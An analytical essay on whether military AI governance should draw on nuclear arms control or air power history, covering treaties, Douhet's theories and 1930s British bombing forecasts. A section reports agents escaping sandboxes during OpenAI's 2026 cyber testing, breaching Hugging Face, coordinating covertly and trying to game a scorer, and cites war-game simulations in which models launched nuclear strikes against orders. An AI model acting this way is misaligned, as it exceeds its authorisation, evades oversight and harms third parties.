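# Military AI compared with nuclear weapons and conventional air power, and what follows for arms control

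## What is being compared, and how comparisons shape arms control

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use, for example to recognise tanks in satellite images, suggest targets, steer drones or plan cyber operations. States have agreed on few limits on it, and the officials and scholars who discuss possible agreements tend to reason from an older technology. Most compare military AI with nuclear weapons, while a smaller group compares it with military aircraft.

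The choice of comparison matters because each suggests different agreements. A government that thinks AI resembles the atomic bomb will look to deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its benefits or by making the action likely to fail. It will also try to keep the technology from other states and send inspectors to those it suspects. A government that thinks AI resembles the aeroplane will expect most countries to acquire it eventually and a large civil industry to develop around it. It will therefore negotiate mainly over how AI is used, although rules of that kind have often given way in war.

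Experts disagree about whether nuclear arms control is a good model for governing AI. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, as a guide. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, likens AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology and proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Horowitz and Kahn, rejects this approach. Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that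 nearly every country has, and they argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more workable schemes.

### Three meanings of military AI

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "AI". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses it for tasks that machines perform and that people used to think required human intelligence. He adds that what counts as AI keeps changing. Scholars expected a machine that won at chess, and later at Go, to count as intelligent, but after each success they reclassified the achievement as ordinary programming. These changes make it harder to define AI in a treaty.

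In arguments about arms control, "AI" covers at least three things. The most familiar is the narrow system that does one military job. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fuses satellite, radar and social media data, software that nominates targets, guidance that takes over when a munition loses contact with its operator, and programs for logistics and office work. This category also includes autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An objection to one type may not apply to another. For instance, the fear that officers will defer too readily to a machine's list of targets has little bearing on a program that schedules paperwork. Wood and colleagues would drop the word "AI" from these debates wherever possible.

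Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies develop them mostly for civilian customers, but armed forces can also use them, which makes them dual use. Training them takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, measured in chips or total operations. Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew ten-billionfold between 2010 and 2022. This need for specialised hardware is the main reason people compare frontier models in particular with bombs that need enriched uranium.

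The last case is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans in every field of thought. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare its possible arrival to the birth of nuclear weapons. The article treats the comparison as sound in a scenario where the first state to build a superintelligence could disable a rival's defences and command systems, but as doubtful in one where even a powerful AI takes years to spread through an economy, as electricity did.

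Many disputes look different once it is clear which of these each side has in mind. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or lacks them, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence could create a similar threshold, but call the concept unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues write about that threshold, so the two works disagree less about nuclear history than about which kind of AI deserves a policy now. In his own article on strategic stability, Horowitz sets general AI aside and examines how specific algorithms might enter nuclear forces. He finds that this depends mostly on a state's confidence in its second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. The surer a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to take risks with AI. That finding neither supports nor undermines MAIM,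 which concerns superintelligence.

Conventional air power is the military use of aircraft with non-nuclear weapons. It includes reconnaissance, support for troops and naval aviation as well as strategic bombing, which means bombing cities, industry or government to win or shape a war directly, without first defeating the enemy's army. Because the definition depends on the weapon, it covers the American B-29s that burned Tokyo with incendiaries in March 1945 but not the B-29 that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima five months later.

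Some scholars distrust both comparisons because they regard AI as a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy and the armed forces. Wood and colleagues quote Paul Scharre's remark that AI "is not a discrete technology, like railroads or airplanes".

### What counts as arms control

Arms control covers agreements or shared restraint over the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. The table lists the main types, and the examples in its last column are options that Lamberth and Scharre discuss.

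| Type | What it restricts | Historical example | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Access by more states or groups to a weapon, or to what they need to make it | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Controls on the export of advanced AI chips |
| Numerical limits | The quantity a state may hold | New START, between the United States and Russia, until it expired in 2026 | Limits on large-scale computing |
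| Bans | Any production, stockpiling or use | Ban on anti-personnel land mines, 1997 | A ban on all small armed drones, however clever their software |
| Rules on use | Conduct with weapons that states may own | The 1907 Hague rule against bombarding undefended towns | Rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels |
| Confidence-building measures | Misunderstanding between rivals, through voluntary steps such as hotlines or incident notices | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | An incidents agreement for autonomous vessels |

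Chip controls can serve an agreement, but the United States imposed its October 2022 controls on China unilaterally, to deny it advanced chip technology. The types of arms control also do not divide neatly between the nuclear and air power comparisons. The superpowers' nuclear rivalry produced hotlines and incident agreements as well as inspections, so it is selective to treat the IAEA as the only nuclear precedent.

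States can restrain themselves without a formal treaty. Lamberth and Scharre count the tacit caution of Washington and Moscow over anti-satellite weapons as a success, though no treaty required it. They judge that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states comply.

### What an analogy does in policy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the fullest account of how scholars use the nuclear comparison. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large databases of scholarly literature, a preprint archive and the web for English-language studies, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works whose main subject was AI risk or governance and which drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or argued for extending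 existing agreements or law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons. The last exclusion matters for arms control because it removes part of the debate over autonomous weapons. The 43 works are good evidence of how people use nuclear history, but weaker evidence of what they think about military AI in general.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where authors usually draw on the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed schemes for international control after 1945. The second is international security, including races, deterrence and control over inputs. The third is international institutions and agreements, where authors repeatedly discuss the IAEA and verification, which means checking whether parties comply with an agreement. The fourth is safety regulation within one country, where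 authors also look at civil aviation, medicines and finance.

Only some of this work tries to copy a nuclear institution. Hatz identifies three other functions:

- The comparison supplies concepts. One group of researchers combined the security dilemma of a nuclear race with the economics of patent races, and found that spending on safety can raise the overall danger if it encourages rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.
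- It supplies cautionary lessons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Proposals that lock in one country's lead in AI may meet the same response.
- It widens the policy imagination. Serious statesmen once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, and some authors cite that precedent when they propose something equally drastic for AI.

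According to Hatz, these functions benefit from some common ground but do not need the close similarity that directly transferring a policy requires. The IAEA shows why direct transfer requires it. The agency has something to inspect because a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn argue more generally that a cartel of exporters can deny a technology to others only while it controls something they cannot get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input, and that chips are only the closest candidate. If they are right, an agency closely modeled on the IAEA would have little to inspect. If chips prove scarce and traceable enough, part of the IAEA model could carry over, even if language models and nuclear weapons have little else in common.

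The claim about the other three functions needs qualifying, because each still requires a match in the mechanism that produced the result. A comparison can hold for one mechanism and fail for another. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only where a leading state offers terms that preserve its lead to a rival strong enough to refuse, though the technologies may differ completely. Concepts also depend on conditions. Mutual nuclear deterrence rests on forces that can survive an attack and strike back, and an author who applies the word "deterrence" to data centres can import the conclusion that a standoff is stable without showing that anything plays the part of those forces. Widening the imagination requires the least similarity, but it also proves the least, since a proposal can be thinkable and still fail.

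Lists of overall resemblances are therefore a poor guide. A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists six things that nuclear weapons and AI share: catastrophic risk, dual use, an edge for great powers, arms races, the potential for mutual assured destruction, and military applications. At least four of the six apply equally to the aeroplane of the 1930s. Some of the differences in the chart, such as AI's wider availability, would also distinguish aircraft from nuclear weapons. A second comparison, with air power, helps to show which features are peculiar to the nuclear case. It also eases the problem, which Hatz finds other scholars raising, that nuclear history is a single case nobody can rerun.

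### When arms control succeeds

Lamberth and Scharre offer a way to judge an arms control proposal without relying on a single historical parallel. Drawing on many past attempts, from medieval bans on the crossbow to the ban on blinding lasers, they argue that success depends on both desirability and feasibility.

Desirability is a state's estimate of a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness". Horribleness covers needless suffering, failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and danger to international stability or the political order. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Fear of retaliation in kind also makes restraint desirable. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied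 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Feasibility has four parts:

- Clarity: states must agree on what they are giving up. Complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- Ability to comply: a government needs enough control over its own forces. A rule that a lost bomber crew can break by accident, as happened over London in 1940, is fragile.
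- Ability to verify: each side needs some way to see what the other is doing, through inspectors or through its own intelligence.
- Number of parties: the fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances.

The Soviet-American missile treaties worked for years despite their complicated rules. Lamberth and Scharre say this was because only two parties had to agree and because the treaties limited production and deployment in peacetime.

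The article is based on a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The scheme builds on lists of factors by two other scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

The scheme's claim that states keep valuable weapons is close to circular if the best evidence of a weapon's value is that states refuse to give it up. Chemical weapons partly answer this objection. CNAS points out that they are useful in battle, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, and most states gave them up anyway. The scheme is also hard to apply to a new technology, because nobody yet knows how valuable or horrible it will be. These problems make the scheme more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

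The checklist gives different results depending on what "AI" means. Narrow systems do badly on verification and number of parties, because software is hard to observe and many countries can write it, but some individual uses may be of so little value that governments would give them up. Frontier models depend on physical chips and have fewer makers, but whole civil industries want them. Superintelligence might involve the fewest parties and be the most tempting, so arms control would depend on whether governments feared it more than they wanted it. These are inferences from the framework, which Lamberth and Scharre themselves apply to specific military uses and to computing hardware.

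### The thinner literature on air power

Nothing comparable to Hatz's 43 works exists for air power. Most work comparing AI with military aviation has a purpose other than arms control. For example, *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) uses the history of interwar navies to advise the Pentagon on experiments, bureaucracy and personnel.

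Others use the history of flight to warn about prediction. *Douhet and the Singularity* (2013), a post on the air power history blog Airminded, compares Giulio Douhet to believers in the singularity, a coming point at which technological change, above all in AI, accelerates and converges. Douhet was an Italian theorist who expected bombers to decide future wars. One of his British contemporaries calculated that bombers sighted at Beachy Head at 11 a.m. would reach the suburbs of London at 11.12, but within a couple of years Beachy Head had a radar station. In the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*, the historian Matthew Dallek writes that early fantasies about aircraft went beyond what the machines could do, and that war then made many of them come true. His subject is cyber power, and he does not discuss treaties on AI.

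Work on governance discusses aviation alongside other cases. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that activists once saw both aviation and atomic energy as possible foundations for a peaceful world order. Horowitz and Kahn are interested in the International Civil Aviation Organization for its civil standards. Lamberth and Scharre come closest to an air power comparison for arms control. They think controlling military AI most resembles controlling industrial weapons around 1900, and they count more than fifteen years between 1868 and 1938 in which the leading powers met to discuss limits. But that history also includes submarines, poison gas and expanding bullets, not just aircraft.

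The imbalance is weak evidence about which comparison fits better. As the Modern War Institute article notes, no other body of strategic thought is as rich as nuclear deterrence theory, and scholars looking for concepts naturally draw on it. Aviation's lessons for the control of AI have to come largely from the history of aviation itself, and few specialists have yet tested whether those lessons apply to AI.

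## Weapon, vehicle or general-purpose technology

An arms control agreement has to name something and say how much of it, or which uses of it, the parties will give up. Warheads were easy to name in nuclear treaties because they are physical devices with a single purpose, governments can count them, and instruments can detect their radiation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how experts told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

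An aircraft is a vehicle, and what it does depends on its load and its orders. B-29s dropped incendiaries on Tokyo and an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. A treaty on air power can limit the aircraft, the bombs or the targets, but each choice leaves a gap. For example, a cap on bombers does not cover airliners that an air force could convert, and a rule on targets does not reduce the fleet.

Military AI is mostly software. Armed forces can install it in a missile, an aircraft, a headquarters or a supply depot, and companies use much of the same code for civilian work. Two drones that look identical may run different programs, and an update can quickly replace one program with the other.

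### The objection to both comparisons

Many specialists conclude that AI is the wrong kind of thing to compare with nuclear weapons or air power. Horowitz (2018), writing only about narrow systems in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with any particular weapon. Brady and Perkins (2019) made the same comparison in *Doors of Perception*, a response to a call for ideas from an American government commission on AI, and suggested that the most useful applications might be in administration and logistics. Paul Scharre, quoted by Wood and colleagues, explicitly rejects the comparison with the aeroplane. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, holds that AI is not itself a military capability, only something that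 other capabilities incorporate.

If AI is a general-purpose technology, a treaty limiting it would make as little sense as a treaty limiting electricity. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both made a category error in their July 2025 policy statements by treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes such treaties outright.

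The objection weakens the nuclear comparison more than the air power comparison. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, define a general-purpose technology by three properties: it can keep improving greatly, it spreads to many different uses in many sectors, and its main benefits depend on changes in the technologies around it. Aircraft improve continually and work in combination with other inventions, but they have a limited range of uses. The military uses of nuclear fission were essentially limited to one weapon, though that weapon changed strategy in ways nobody foresaw. Ding and Dafoe admit that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose. By their criteria, aircraft are closer to AI than nuclear warheads are, but their range of uses is still too narrow.

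Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should ask whether a particular system is acceptable for a particular job, and should never try to govern "AI" as such, even within the armed forces alone. Naval history offers some support for this. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the submarine tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan. Submarines of that era ran on electric motors under water, but no treaty ever limited electricity. The general-purpose objection is therefore strong against an agreement on AI as a whole but much weaker against agreements on things that contain it.

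Naming particular systems in a treaty is difficult, however, because one product can combine several technologies. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American data company Palantir, which combines image recognition, language processing and a tool for asking questions in plain English. A treaty would have to specify which of these it covered. Wood and colleagues also concede that a system's design rarely determines whether its use is permissible, which depends largely on the context and on the limits its operators set. A list of banned systems would therefore also need rules on use.

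### What electricity did to armed forces

Social scientists often compared AI with electricity, but Ding and Dafoe found that hardly anyone had studied how electricity affected military power. Their case study of electricity compares Britain with Russia from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. They use the submarine, a narrower invention of the same period, as a control.

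Armed forces used electricity for many separate tasks, most of them undramatic. The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris, telegraphs helped the Prussian army mobilise quickly in 1870, and by 1914 around half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one central position. Electricity also raised industrial output. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent by 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when war broke out in 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute this surge in production to cheap, plentiful electricity, so even the rise of air power owed something to a general-purpose technology.

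All this took decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Part of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have used radio as early as 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

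Russia fell behind in military uses of electricity despite its early inventions. Its forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, the first radio jamming in combat, and Japan had sent a delegation to study Russia's electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when the First World War cut off foreign components, its industry could not replace them. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their messages, so the Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Russian submarines, however, were close to British standards. Ding and Dafoe infer from this contrast that the problem was Russia's thin electrical industry rather than a generally backward economy or officer corps. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because Russian submarines also relied on German diesel-electric engines.

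Ding and Dafoe predict that AI's gains in logistics, communications, intelligence and manufacturing will together matter more than autonomous weapons. They expect a wide base of ordinary AI engineers to be more valuable to an armed force than a few star researchers. They also doubt that countries that start late will catch up, whereas Horowitz had suggested that AI driven by civilian companies might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. That date is based on a single case. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer technologies are adopted faster, and they wrote before general language models came into wide use.

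Early predictions about military electricity hold a lesson for anyone drafting an AI treaty. In the late nineteenth century, inventors and journalists expected electricity to produce rays and shocks that would kill whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and one of the best-informed observers of the time, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Diplomats who tried to control military electricity in 1900 would probably have banned a death ray that never existed and ignored the radio. An AI treaty that lists forbidden uses could fail in the same way, so it would need a procedure for revising the list.

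### The case for keeping the nuclear comparison

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, know these objections. Following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they accept that private companies lead AI development, that AI needs less physical infrastructure than the bomb did, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They still focus on nuclear precedents because they consider the dangers comparable in scale, because the nuclear powers left the longest record of rivals building agreements they could verify, and because AI researchers already have some intuitive grasp of deterrence.

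Comparable dangers are a reason to want an agreement, and shared intuitions help explain one, but neither shows that AI can be counted under a treaty. The record of verified agreements is a better argument. However, those agreements depended on physical measurements such as the neutron test, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system in advance. They also note that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had a formal verification system, and they attribute this to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the civilian value of most of the work. They expect military AI to be even harder to inspect.

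Their most specific proposal partly answers the objection. They would limit compute only for military AI, on the hypothesis that computing power tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this before anyone builds a treaty on it. Another difficulty is that arms manufacturers have partnered with AI companies to adapt frontier models, so most of the computing may take place in a civilian data centre before an armed force receives the model.

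A stronger reply is that AI as a whole may be as diffuse as electricity, but developers train frontier models in a small number of large data centres full of specialised chips. Lonergan, who prefers the electricity comparison, notes that a rival could threaten the chips, the buildings and their energy supply. Electricity had similar weak points. According to Ding and Dafoe, Allied planners in the Second World War ranked German electric power among their highest bombing priorities but later gave it lower priority. The American survey of the bombing concluded that systematic attacks on electric power would have crippled German war industry. A general-purpose technology can thus depend on a few large installations, which an agreement could limit.

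Limits on training can work, but they don't control what happens afterwards, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to other computers. In a paper on international security, OpenAI distinguishes frontier systems from narrow applications such as image recognition, but adds that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. If that continues, limits on frontier training will affect a growing share of military AI and more of civilian life.

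### Five applications

The disagreement is easier to handle when considering particular uses. The table lists five, with the closest comparison for each and what negotiators could plausibly limit. These pairings are an inference from the arguments above, and none of these specialists proposes them as a scheme.

| Application | Closest comparison | What an agreement could limit | What would escape it |
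|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | Air power, for its rules on targets | Categories of target; human review before an attack | The software, which resembles any other program |
| Drone swarm | Air power | Number, size or armament of drones; where they may fly | The degree of autonomy, which an update can change |
| Cyber agent | Neither | Attacks on hospitals or nuclear command systems; conditions for testing | Copies, and attacks that nobody can trace |
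| Logistics model | Electricity | Almost nothing | Its whole contribution to military strength |
| Frontier training run | Nuclear weapons, in part | Computing power; size of facilities; advance notice | Copies of the finished model |

A drone swarm is the easiest to classify because it consists of aircraft. Limits on the aircraft would also cover remotely piloted drones, and governments that rely on those may find the limits unacceptable. Targeting software has more in common with an air force's target lists than with its bombers. A government could promise that an officer will examine each proposed target, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the officer spends ten minutes or ten seconds on it.

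A cyber agent is an AI program that attacks or defends computer networks with little supervision. It has no airframe to count and needs no fissile material. Lonergan observes that great powers have largely failed to deter rivals from developing and using malicious cyber tools, but done better at deterring specific attacks. This is a reason to prefer agreements about targets to agreements about possession.

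Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces most with organisation, planning and supply. If they are right, a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the most valuable military uses of AI untouched. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that arms control will restrain military power as well as particular weapons.

Frontier training runs are the strongest case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons, but their purpose is less clear than a bomb programme's because the same model may later be used to write advertisements or plan air strikes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, judges traditional arms control unsuited to artificial general intelligence and proposes an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. If a model can serve both purposes,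 the cartel would have to make that distinction after training, when the physical evidence is weakest.

### When companies lead

The private sector leads in AI, whereas governments ran the programmes that produced nuclear weapons. Aviation is a partial precedent for this private lead. Private inventors and firms built the early aeroplanes, but air forces soon became the main customers for combat aircraft and specified what they wanted. Ding and Dafoe add that military aircraft technology has become less dependent on civil aviation over time. Electricity is a closer precedent. Fiske complained in 1896 that Americans had invested many times more in electrical research than in all the navy's ships, and that most of the navy's skilled electricians had left for civilian life.

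*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes frontier laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. A laboratory can change the level of risk just by releasing a model. But states sign the treaties, and a government can promise only what its law allows it to impose on companies. Britain and the United States could order their air forces to obey a rule on bombing, but a government that agrees to limit training runs has to make a private firm give up revenue, and may depend on that firm's engineers to explain whether the firm has complied. Lonergan points out that the firm's interests may differ from the government's, and that a rival state may end up trying to deter the firm directly.

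### When the system acts outside its orders

AI systems can now take long series of actions that nobody ordered. A warhead does not pick its own target, and for most of the history of air power, crews decided where aircraft went. Crews made mistakes and sometimes disobeyed, but commanders could question and punish them. Some of the evidence that AI systems act without orders comes from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models acting as national decision-makers escalated conflicts, and one in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Sceptics can reply that a model in a war game controls no real weapons and may be responding to the script.

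That reply does not apply to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The tests ran in environments meant to be isolated from the internet, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human had directed them to do any of this.

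*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each running in a separate environment, exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often aimed to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores, because its scorer lacked the check they were trying to defeat. One agent wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

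The outside investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, and the terms excluded how well its safeguards worked and how far the breach extended. OpenAI's own report covers a longer period, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. One internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening.

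OpenAI's models were not military systems, and a test with reduced safeguards is poor evidence of how often a fielded weapon would misbehave. But the delay in identifying the attacker matters for arms control. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July, and said so publicly the next day. If a government's system had broken into a rival's military network, the government might have denied the attack in good faith while the rival prepared to respond to what looked like deliberate aggression.

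Agreements on bombers and warheads mostly cover what people decide to do, with some allowance for accidents. The bomber crew over London in 1940 had lost its way, whereas OpenAI's agents were working on the task the company had set, using means it had tried to rule out. A promise not to attack hospitals binds the officers who give orders, but it may not stop a system that enters a hospital's network while pursuing some other goal.

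An agreement on military AI would therefore need to cover containment: how a state isolates the systems it tests, how quickly it can shut them down, and how it answers for damage that nobody ordered. Biological laboratories may be a closer precedent for these duties than bombers or warheads, because a pathogen, like an AI system, can escape without anyone meaning to release it. Communication channels between governments could reduce confusion after an incident if the state that owns the system has noticed what it did.

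## How much military advantage the technology gives, and how fast

Governments give up a weapon more readily when they expect it to add little to their military strength. Nuclear weapons and conventional aircraft added to military strength in different ways, and people who argue about military AI often assume it will follow one pattern or the other without saying so.

A state gains a new military power once it has one crude atomic bomb and a way to deliver it, even if its crews are badly trained and its generals have hardly thought about how to use it. The United States needed about 300 B-29s to burn central Tokyo, but only one to destroy most of Hiroshima. This power had limits, however. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still felt able to reject the Baruch Plan.

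Aircraft gave a gradual advantage. One more bomber made almost no difference to a war, and an air force's effectiveness depended on its size, training and doctrine (its settled ideas about how to fight), and on the enemy's countermeasures. Many experts between the world wars expected something much closer to a threshold. Their predictions are worth examining because they were specific, governments acted on them, and a war then tested them.

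### Douhet's argument

Tami Davis Biddle, a historian at the U.S. Army War College, sets out the early theories of bombing in *Air Power and Warfare* (2019). The best known is that of Giulio Douhet, whose book *The Command of the Air* appeared in 1921. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Nothing on the ground can stop an aircraft in flight. Anti-aircraft guns might bring down a few, as a musket fired into the air might occasionally hit a swallow.
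2. Defence is therefore hopeless, and a country should put its effort into attack. Its air force must first fight for command of the air, meaning the freedom to fly where it wants while the enemy cannot.
3. Bombers can then strike factories, railways, communications and government offices with explosives, incendiaries and gas.
4. Civilians, and factory workers above all, cannot keep living and working under such attacks, so their government will ask for terms.
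5. Armies and navies can do nothing to prevent this, which means that air forces will decide wars, and decide them quickly.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Biddle uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force, which needs no cooperation from the enemy, and coercion, which works only if the enemy chooses to give in. An army that occupies a country uses brute force. Bombers cannot hold ground, so a theory that they will win wars has to assume how the people being bombed will behave.

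Douhet and his contemporaries had little evidence about how bombing affected civilians. Germany's raids on Britain in the First World War were small, and observers tended to interpret them to fit what they already believed. Many in the British elite took the public's demands for better air defence as a sign of panic. Biddle finds from primary sources that people were indignant rather than terrorised. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's long-range bombers in 1918, argued that the psychological effect of bombing far exceeded the physical effect. He had few aircraft at the time and needed to justify them. After the war he headed the Royal Air Force, and the same argument helped him defend its independence from the army and navy.

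### The British forecast of the 1930s

British officials expressed these fears as numerical estimates. Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) describes how they did this in its first two chapters, *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences*.

In 1924 the Air Staff examined sixteen German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff estimated that the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which works out at 52 casualties per ton. The Air Staff rounded this to fifty and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

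Planners then multiplied fifty casualties per ton by the tonnage they thought Germany could deliver, and the tonnage kept rising. The 1924 estimate was 100 tons on London in the first day and less thereafter. By 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours. That year a government committee studying compensation assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At fifty casualties per ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. In March 1939 the Air Ministry estimated an average of 700 tons a day over the first fortnight, which implies about 163,000 deaths at the same casualty rate and the committee's ratio of killed to injured.

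Small changes in the assumptions greatly changed the result. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* takes the 3,500 tons for the first day, 700 tons a day after that, and a later official ratio of 24 deaths and 24 serious injuries per ton. Over sixty days, those figures give more than a million deaths.

A later chapter of Titmuss's history, *Arithmetic of Stress*, compares the forecasts with the war.

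| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| British civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| People made homeless | Little studied | About 2,250,000 by June 1941 |

Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom over the whole war. This was nearly twice the tonnage implied by the sixty-day forecast, but it killed about a tenth as many people as predicted. The forecasters had expected the bombs to fall much faster and to kill far more people per ton.

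### Why the forecast failed

The ratio was unsound from the start. Two of the sixteen raids accounted for more than 40 per cent of the casualties. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. The official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, not 21. Using that weight and counting only people hit by German bombs lowers the ratio to about 38 casualties per ton. The Air Staff also had a First World War figure for the whole country, sixteen casualties per ton, but chose the London figure because London was so densely populated. The national figure turned out to be close to the rate in large British cities in 1940 and 1941.

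By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs had come from. New evidence did not correct it. In 1938 the Home Office raised the estimate to 72 based on a few raids on Barcelona, in which 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, which gave 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not establish whether all the officials who needed these figures ever saw them.

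The forecasters also assumed that people would stay where they were. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about twenty casualties in areas with more than forty people per acre, but only 2.9 in areas with fewer than five. Evacuation therefore saved lives even when people moved only a few miles, and shelters spread out those who stayed.

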